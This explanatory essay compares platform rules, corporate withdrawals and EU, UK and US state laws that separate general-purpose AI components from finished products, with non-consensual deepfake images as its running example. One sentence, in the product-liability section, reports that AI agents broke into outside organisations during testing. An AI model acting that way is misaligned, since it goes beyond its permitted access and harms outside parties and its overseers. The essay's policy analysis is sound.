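A hosting site can enforce its rules by deleting files, without going to court. In June 2019 an anonymous programmer withdrew DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, within days of its becoming widely known, saying that people were too likely to misuse it. Copies were already circulating, and GitHub deleted several of them the next month.

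In 2024 GitHub adopted a specific rule against projects that are designed for, encourage or promote making non-consensual intimate images with synthetic media. PyTorch is safe under both this rule and *Cox*. A face-swapping program whose instructions recommended it for making fake nude images of classmates would violate GitHub's rule and fail the *Cox* test, because the instructions encourage the abuse. When an author encourages nothing openly, GitHub's "designed for" test is stricter than *Cox*. Under *Cox*, lawful uses in film and satire would stop a face-swapping program from counting as tailored to abuse, whatever its author intended. GitHub can consider what the author designed the program for, which its name or default settings may reveal.

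Judging a project by its description spares general tools and is fairly easy, because a moderator doesn't have to run the code. It is also easy to evade, because if two projects share the same code, the one with the more careful description will survive. The deepfake project's leaders adopted their public statement partly to satisfy the sites they depended on, and it didn't change what the program could do. Even so, abusive tools that can't advertise their purpose are harder for beginners to find and attract fewer people who want to misuse them.

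Enforcement has been patchy. Wired reported in January 2025 that more than a dozen programs used to make non-consensual sexual images were still on GitHub. Hugging Face has a consent rule and acts on individual cases. In June 2022 it blocked access to GPT-4chan, a language model that a YouTuber had trained on a notoriously racist message board, but people had already downloaded it more than a thousand times.

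Rules on one site can also move material to another. Civitai banned all models of real people in May 2025, after pressure from its payment processors. Two months later 404 Media, a technology news site, found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where a group of users had organised to preserve them. The payment companies make no machine-learning products, but their pressure led to a ban that years of criticism from researchers had not. It worked only on Civitai because Hugging Face was not under the same pressure.

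Google Colab hosts code and lets people run it on Google's processors from a web browser. Some of this computing is free, which made Colab popular with deepfake makers who had no graphics card. In May 2022 Google added deepfakes to its list of forbidden activities, which also included password cracking and cryptocurrency mining. Users who tried to run DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swapping program, got a warning that they might lose access to Colab. TechCrunch found that another well-known deepfake program still ran normally, so Google seemed to be blocking particular programs rather than deepfakes in general.

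Colab's rule applied regardless of design or consent, so it covered harmless parody as well as abuse. That is a modest drawback, since people could still make parodies elsewhere. Google could impose the rule because the code ran on its machines. Even then, it recognised the program more easily than the user's purpose, and it might have missed a slightly altered copy. Google did not publish how many people it had stopped.

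### Withdrawal

Some makers have stopped supplying their work. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a fast and widely used program for finding objects in pictures and video. In February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had given up computer vision research, although he loved it, because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore". He could not withdraw the code he had already published. Two months later Alexey Bochkovskiy and two colleagues released a fourth version of YOLO, and other developers have since released many more.

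Redmon's decision had no visible effect on the spread of object detection, but it ended his own part in it, which is what mattered in Bernard Williams's story of George the chemist. Someone who judges choices only by their outcomes will see little point in Redmon's, except perhaps as an example to others.

A company that supplies its customers under contract can stop serving a particular one. In 2018, after its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract to supply the US military with AI that could improve drone targeting. Widder and colleagues observe that this was politically difficult but simple to carry out, because Google only had to let the contract end. Palantir, a data-analysis company, later took over much of the work.

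Microsoft went further in September 2025, when it cut off services that a military customer was already using. In February 2025 the Associated Press had described how the Israeli military used Microsoft's products. Employees then protested, and about a dozen lost their jobs or faced arrest, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance*. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and further fact-finding by an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to target or harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. The company added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

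On 6 August *The Guardian* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Amnesty International describes a system that collected, replayed and analysed millions of civilian calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September its president, Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services.

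Smith wrote that the investigators never opened the customer's files and instead reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence supporting parts of *The Guardian*'s report, including how much storage the ministry used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. Smith thanked the newspaper because its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its customer privacy promises.

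Microsoft therefore missed the misuse partly because of its policy of not reading customers' files. The policy is defensible, since hospitals and dissidents also need that privacy. But Microsoft could act without reading files, because its billing and storage records became useful once journalists had told it what to look for. It presumably held similar records in May, when its reviewers found nothing. Its statements do not make clear whether the reviewers did not know what to look for or did not look hard enough.

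The unit seems to have lost less than the announcement suggested, and nobody has shown that the surveillance stopped or shrank. According to a *Guardian* report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, the unit appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before the cut-off. Intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

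Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) welcomed the decision as a first step and asked the company to review all its business with the Israeli authorities. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other products. In May 2026 EFF, an American digital-rights group, joined four other organisations in asking Microsoft to publish the findings of its investigation. Soon afterwards, news outlets reported that the company had fired the head of its Israeli business. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed whether the investigation was the reason.

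Microsoft announced the end of the inquiry on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). The findings of fact had not changed, according to Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF’s use*, but Microsoft promised employees more ways to raise concerns, including anonymously. It also promised closer checks before it signs national-security contracts and a review of how it manages security clearances in some countries, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). Clearances matter because employees who hold them may learn things about a customer that they are not allowed to tell their employer. Checks before a contract can identify a risky customer but can't show what the customer does afterwards,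 and anonymous reports may prove more useful for that.

### What makers could see, and what anyone has measured

Makers of downloadable components have mostly influenced the people and settings around a tool, while several makers of hosted services have acted against a particular user or file. Hosts and cloud providers usually acted after journalists, researchers or victims had told them what was happening, and a developer of downloadable software learned of sexual uses from crash reports, so the two groups differ less in what they can see than people often assume. A cloud provider would learn who its customers are from mandatory customer checks, but Microsoft already knew who its customers were.

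Most of the evidence on whether these measures work concerns people who got around them. After Oligo complained, GitLab, a code-hosting site, deleted the Ray attackers' account on 5 November 2025, and by 10 November they were using GitHub. GitHub deleted their files on 17 November, and they started again the same day. Models banned from Civitai moved to Hugging Face, and Unit 8200 moved its recordings. People who give up when they are blocked leave no trace, so these cases probably make the measures look less effective than they are.

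The closure of MrDeepFakes, then the largest website for deepfake pornography, suggests that withdrawing service can have a larger visible effect than any licence or community rule has had. The site had operated for years when it shut down in May 2025. A notice on the site said that a critical service provider had permanently ended its service and that the resulting loss of data made it impossible to continue. The notice didn't name the provider or explain why it had left, and nobody knows how much of the site's audience went elsewhere.

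Such effects can be measured better. After Reddit closed several hateful forums in 2015, Eshwar Chandrasekharan and colleagues followed the people who had used two of them. More of these users than expected left the site, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%. The researchers could not tell what the users who left did afterward. Hugging Face could run a similar study by adding filters to its image editors a few at a time and counting how many blocked users try another editor. PyTorch's developers could not run one, because they don't know who uses their library. Neither GitHub nor Hugging Face seems to have published such a study.

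## How laws separate general-purpose components from finished products

Legislators have to decide in advance who has a duty, whereas GitHub's moderators can judge each project by what its author designed it to do. A law's wording must be something courts can apply to a numerical library, an image editor and a rented processor. Some people doubt that any wording can do this, because the same code can be a harmless part of one program and carry out the abuse in another. Lawmakers in Europe and two American states have tried, and they have drawn the line between general-purpose components and finished products in different places.

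### Open components in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though its duties begin in stages. Its most detailed rules are for high-risk systems, which Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* describes as those that can seriously endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants is one example. The provider, meaning the company that puts such a system on the market, must test it, document it and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

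A provider may know little about parts that other people made. The fourth paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 25* therefore requires the provider and anyone who supplies a model, tool, service or component for the system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The paragraph exempts suppliers who offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence. General-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are not exempt even under an open licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, adds that developers of open components should be encouraged to document their work.

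A firm that sells a program for finding tumours in scans needs no agreement with PyTorch's developers, but it probably needs one with the cloud company whose processors run the program, and with the maker of any proprietary library inside it. The exemption depends on the licence and on public access, so the Act treats a framework written by Google's employees the same as one written by volunteers. The duty on suppliers is modest, because they must help a customer obey the Act but need not look for abuse.

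The Act has a separate exemption for open-source AI systems, but it does not cover high-risk or prohibited ones. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from the American law firm Orrick, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited" for this reason. The tumour program would still be high-risk if its maker gave it away under an open licence.

Nobody yet knows how well the line in Article 25 works. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it to December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and to August 2028 for those in regulated products, such as medical devices.

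### A European ban on AI that undresses people

The same July amendments added a ban that is more relevant to the case of the woman in the photographs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans putting on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

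Under the regulation's twelfth recital, the ban covers a supplier's system only if it is intended to make such images, or if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Safeguards can include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and acting on complaints. The EU thus combines the intent view with the foresight view, whereas under *Cox* a maker that never encourages abuse is safe as long as its tool has substantial lawful uses.

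The ban doesn't cover PyTorch because it isn't an AI system, and the recital leaves suppliers free to develop the technical ability to edit images. The ban does cover someone who publishes a Space for undressing people, and it probably covers the popular image editors on Hugging Face unless they have good filters. Most of the editors that AI Forensics tested undressed people on request, so the result looks both foreseeable and reproducible.

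The law is harder to apply to downloadable tools. Safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". Stable Diffusion's original filter, which users could switch off by changing a line or two, would probably fail. But when someone gets past a safeguard, the developer only has to take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases as an example. A developer can't recall old copies but can improve the next version, so having less control reduces its duty but doesn't remove it.

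Two gaps remain. First, the AI Act treats a model as only one part of an AI system, which also needs something like a user interface, so the thousands of adapted models on sites like Civitai may not be covered until somebody builds them into a program. Second, the ban applies to suppliers and users of systems, so it is unclear whether it covers a site that stores another person's Space. The Digital Services Act, another EU law, gives hosts a reason to act, because a host that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can lose its protection from liability. The man himself will mostly be subject to criminal law, since the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.

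### The Python Software Foundation and the stewards

The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, covers security flaws in software and connected devices. It requires manufacturers to design their products securely and fix vulnerabilities for years after sale. The European Commission's first draft, from September 2022, exempted open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But it counted as commercial both charging for technical support and offering a platform through which the maker earns money from other services.

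In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation objected that developers of open components might be held legally and financially responsible for how other people used those components in commercial products, although the developers earned nothing from those products. The foundation is an American non-profit that looks after the Python programming language and runs the Python Package Index, the site from which most people install libraries like PyTorch. It gives both away but also runs events and raises money. It wanted responsibility to fall on whoever sells the finished product, and an explicit exemption for public software repositories.

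The final law, adopted in October 2024, met most of these objections. It exempts software that its makers do not monetise, and company donations to a project do not by themselves make it commercial. Hosting packages on an open repository does not count as supplying them to the market. A manufacturer that builds an open component into its product must check the component, report any flaw it finds to the maintainers, and share any fix it writes.

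Lawmakers also created a category called the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use. It must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain serious flaws and incidents, but it cannot be fined. Manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. They have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, and most of the remaining duties begin on 11 December 2027.

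The foundation that runs PyTorch appears to be a steward. Its policy would have to cover security flaws like the one involving tampered model files, which its developers were already fixing. Deepfakes fall outside such a policy, because a program that makes fake nude images of people need not have a security flaw.

The law shows that legislators can give an organisation a small duty that fits its role. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) cites the law's treatment of stewards as an example of a lighter regime tailored to open source.

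### When defective software hurts someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products without proving carelessness. It treats software as a product, and the manufacturer of a defective component can be liable alongside the finished product's manufacturer. Like the American component-part doctrine, it protects a component's maker if the fault lies in the finished product's design. The directive does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company puts a faulty library of this kind into a product it sells, the injured person can claim from the company but not from the library's volunteer developers.

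The directive could cover some misuse. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A woman made ill by sexual images of herself created with a commercial image editor might argue that the editor was defective because it produced nude images of strangers on request. She would have to persuade a court that the public is entitled to expect an editor to refuse such requests, and the new ban in the AI Act should make that easier.

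Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive into national law, and it covers only products put on the market after that date. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person could not rely on the directive directly against a private company. A court would apply the existing national law, interpreting it as far as possible to fit the directive.

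Europe has no matching rule for careless suppliers whose products are not defective, so for now these claims depend on each country's own law. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over faults by AI companies. In the podcast interview *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several members of the European Parliament now see gaps in the law because of recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organisations during testing.

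### California's age signals

California passed a law about children that unintentionally covered library authors, and corrected it within a year. The California Legislature's *AB-1043 Age verification signals* (2025) requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, then send applications a signal that places the user in one of four age groups. Developers must request the signal when a person downloads and launches their application. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

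The first version defined an application as any software application that a user may run on a general-purpose computer. A developer was anyone who "owns, maintains, or controls" one, and an application store was almost any public site that distributes other people's applications. Under these definitions, GitHub and the Python Package Index could be application stores, and a volunteer who maintained a small command-line program could be a developer. Slater adds that the law seemed to make people responsible for code that others had incorporated into an operating system or application.

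The penalty is up to $2,500 for each affected child for a negligent violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one. If 300 children ran the volunteer's program, one negligent violation could cost up to $750,000. Many versions of Linux, a free operating system, have no central accounts, so their maintainers would have had to build an age-checking service before they could comply.

Successive summaries on CalMatters (2026) show that the repair bill, AB 1856, began as a set of minor changes, later expanded to cover web browsers and websites, and finally dropped them. In May, EFF welcomed an exemption for open-source operating systems but still opposed the bill because it covered browsers and websites. After senators removed those, EFF withdrew its opposition in a letter (Alajaji, 2026, *A.B. 1856*), though it still thinks the underlying law is unconstitutional.

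*AB 1856* (GovBuddy, 2026), which the governor signed on 10 September, counts a software component as an application only if someone offers it to consumers through a store as a standalone program. A developer is now someone who owns an application in such a store, or maintains or controls its hosting there. Anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, change and pass it on no longer counts as an operating-system provider.

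PyTorch is clearly outside this definition because nobody offers it to consumers as an application. A face-swapping app in a phone's app store meets the definition, whatever libraries it uses. The test depends on how the software reaches the public, so a maintainer can apply it without knowing anything about particular users. That makes it one of the clearest distinctions in any of these laws, although AB 1856 does not concern misuse.

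The law's exemption for open licences mentions applications as well as operating systems, but it appears only in the definition of an operating-system provider. EFF pointed out this ambiguity in May, and it remains in the final text. A volunteer who gives away an openly licensed photo editor through an app store may therefore still have a developer's duties. EFF also found it unclear what happens when a company builds an open-source operating system into a commercial product.

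### Colorado's version

Colorado's similar law, *Senate Bill 26-051*, signed in June 2026, is more careful on both points. It exempts both operating-system providers and developers who use open licences, but only if they place no technical or contractual restrictions on installing modified versions. A phone maker that starts from open code but locks its phones against altered software would lose the exemption.

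The law also leaves out code repositories and applications that come from free public ones, and it covers only stores that distribute applications commercially. According to the legislature's summary, *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026), operating systems must offer the age question on devices that people already own before January 2029. The main duties begin on 1 July 2028, eighteen months after California's, so Colorado's legislators will have time to see how California's law works.

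### "Made or adapted"

In February 2025 the British government proposed a new offence in its Crime and Policing Bill, aimed at AI tools for creating child sexual abuse images. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply anything "made or adapted" for creating such images or helping to create them. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

The offence depends on whether a tool was "made or adapted" for abuse. PyTorch was made for machine learning in general and Stable Diffusion for generating pictures in general, so neither fits that wording, even though abusers use both. A small file of extra model weights trained to produce abuse images does fit, as does a guide or program built around that file. The offence can therefore cover one person's adaptation without covering the general-purpose tools it is built on.

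The Computer Misuse Act, an older British law, has no such wording. Since 2008 the Act has made it an offence to supply a tool "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking. Security researchers complained that their testing tools could fall under it, because attackers use the same ones. Prosecutors had to issue guidance on how to tell lawful supply from criminal supply. If lawmakers had used that test for image tools, the maintainers of a popular library could have had reason to worry, since they can be nearly sure that somebody will misuse it.

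A purpose test also misses some suppliers who deserve attention, such as a careless company whose general image editor will make fake nudes of anyone but was not made or adapted for abuse. The British offence concerns children, so it would not help the woman in the photographs, though in December 2025 the government said it would also ban tools for creating fake nude images.

### Size, and the bills in Congress

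Some rules apply only above a certain scale. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Openly licensed models that pose a systemic risk lose the lighter treatment they would otherwise get. Adapting an image model to someone's face for 15 minutes on a gaming card takes at most about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, less than a hundred-millionth of that threshold. A limit on scale can therefore exempt ordinary developers, along with almost everyone who uses these models to abuse other individuals.

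Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 also focus on the largest developers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which is only a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That would not help the woman in the photographs, because her abuser intended everything his tool did.

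Library maintainers seem to fall outside all three bills, which regulate models. Cloud companies may still be affected, because the SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, and officials would struggle to enforce such limits without knowing who was renting thousands of chips.

### The tests side by side

The table applies each test to four things that might contribute to a deepfake. The licence has its own row because several of these laws depend on it.

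| Test | Where it appears | PyTorch | Free program made to undress people | General image editor run by a company | Rented processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | British offence; first part of the EU ban | Outside | Covered | Outside | Outside |
| Commercial activity | Cyber Resilience Act; Product Liability Directive | Outside, or a steward's light duties | Outside | Covered | Covered if part of a product |
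| Control | Corrective duties under the EU ban | Almost none after release | Almost none after release | Can filter requests and close accounts | Can close accounts |
| Scale | AI Act's rules for the largest models | Nothing to measure | Far too small | Usually too small | Misuse is far too small to notice |
| Licence | AI Act, Article 25; California; Colorado | Exempt | Exempt if openly licensed | No exemption | No exemption |

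Every test exempts PyTorch or nearly does, which is some evidence that a workable line can be drawn at the general-purpose end. The free program for undressing people in photos is the worst item in the table, yet only a purpose test reliably covers it, and tests based on money or licences would exempt it. A purpose test misses the company's image editor, although the company could easily act to prevent abuse. The EU's ban covers both because it applies to systems intended for abuse and to systems whose makers neglect safeguards, and it adjusts the duty to the maker's degree of control.

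The trade-off is that the ban's wording is vaguer. A maintainer can quickly tell whether a library is a stand-alone consumer application, but may need a lawyer to judge whether a safeguard is "adequate". That vagueness is more tolerable for a company that runs an image editor than for a volunteer.

### Should an open licence matter at all?

Slater argues that a developer's duties should follow from what the developer actually knows and controls. He says lawmakers too often picture a single company that builds a product, distributes it and can supervise its users, which is not how many open-source projects work. He does not want a blanket exemption for open source, and he thinks California's age rules can still work where companies have the accounts and equipment to apply them. He also concludes that fixing those rules depended on people with technical and legal expertise taking part, and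 small projects often have nobody who can read a bill in time.

Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, is sceptical of special treatment for open generative AI. He was formerly an in-house lawyer at Ai2, a non-profit that releases open models. He argues that copying books without permission, violating privacy or breaking a contract is no more acceptable because the result is free. He finds little evidence that open generative AI benefits society more than the proprietary kind, and thinks its supporters underrate the risk of deliberate misuse, including non-consensual intimate images. He would allow only a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions.

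Atkinson and Slater disagree less than their positions suggest. Atkinson's legal examples are mostly wrongs that developers commit themselves while building a model, and Slater's principle doesn't excuse these, because a company knows and controls what it copies. Neither writer would object much to PyTorch, which contains no copied novels and whose developers can't supervise anyone who uses it. Both have reason to dislike a rule that depends on the licence alone. Article 25 exempts a wealthy company with an open library but not a small firm with a closed one, although the wealthy company could more easily answer a hospital supplier's questions.

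Slater and Atkinson disagree about releases like Stable Diffusion. Under Slater's principle, the developer has little responsibility after release, because its control ends with the download. Atkinson would hold the developer to the same standard as a company that keeps its model on its own servers and filters requests. Slater's principle has the same weakness as the American promise to cryptocurrency developers, since both reward makers for giving up control. Atkinson's could make open release of image models impossible in practice if the standard required monitoring that nobody can do on other people's computers. Perhaps the fairest answer is to apply Slater's test at the moment of release, when the developer still controls the model and can choose the training data, test for abuse and decide whether to publish.

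In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that it is a mistake to call a whole AI system "open" or "closed". They divide it into computing power, data, source code, model weights, system prompts (the standing instructions that a company gives its model), operational control and records, the application, and the people involved. Each can be more or less open, and the benefits and dangers of openness differ for each. They criticise the EU's AI Act for oversimplifying this. They also warn that treating openness as all or nothing makes a ban on open models seem natural. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came close to such a ban for the most capable models. They think it would have demanded safeguards that no developer can enforce once a model's weights are public.

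Their approach suits the deepfake case. An image editor on Hugging Face may combine open source code, open weights, undisclosed training data and records that only the operator can see. Publishing the code adds little danger because many programs do the same arithmetic, but publishing the weights gives an abuser most of what they need. The operator should have a duty to investigate complaints because only it can see the records, whatever the licences on the other parts allow.

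A law with eight components, each open to a different degree, would be hard to draft because lawmakers could get many more definitions wrong, and California took eleven months to fix a few. But lawmakers don't have to regulate all eight at once. AB 1856 separated a component from an application in one sentence, and Article 25 already treats general-purpose models differently from the tools people use to build them.
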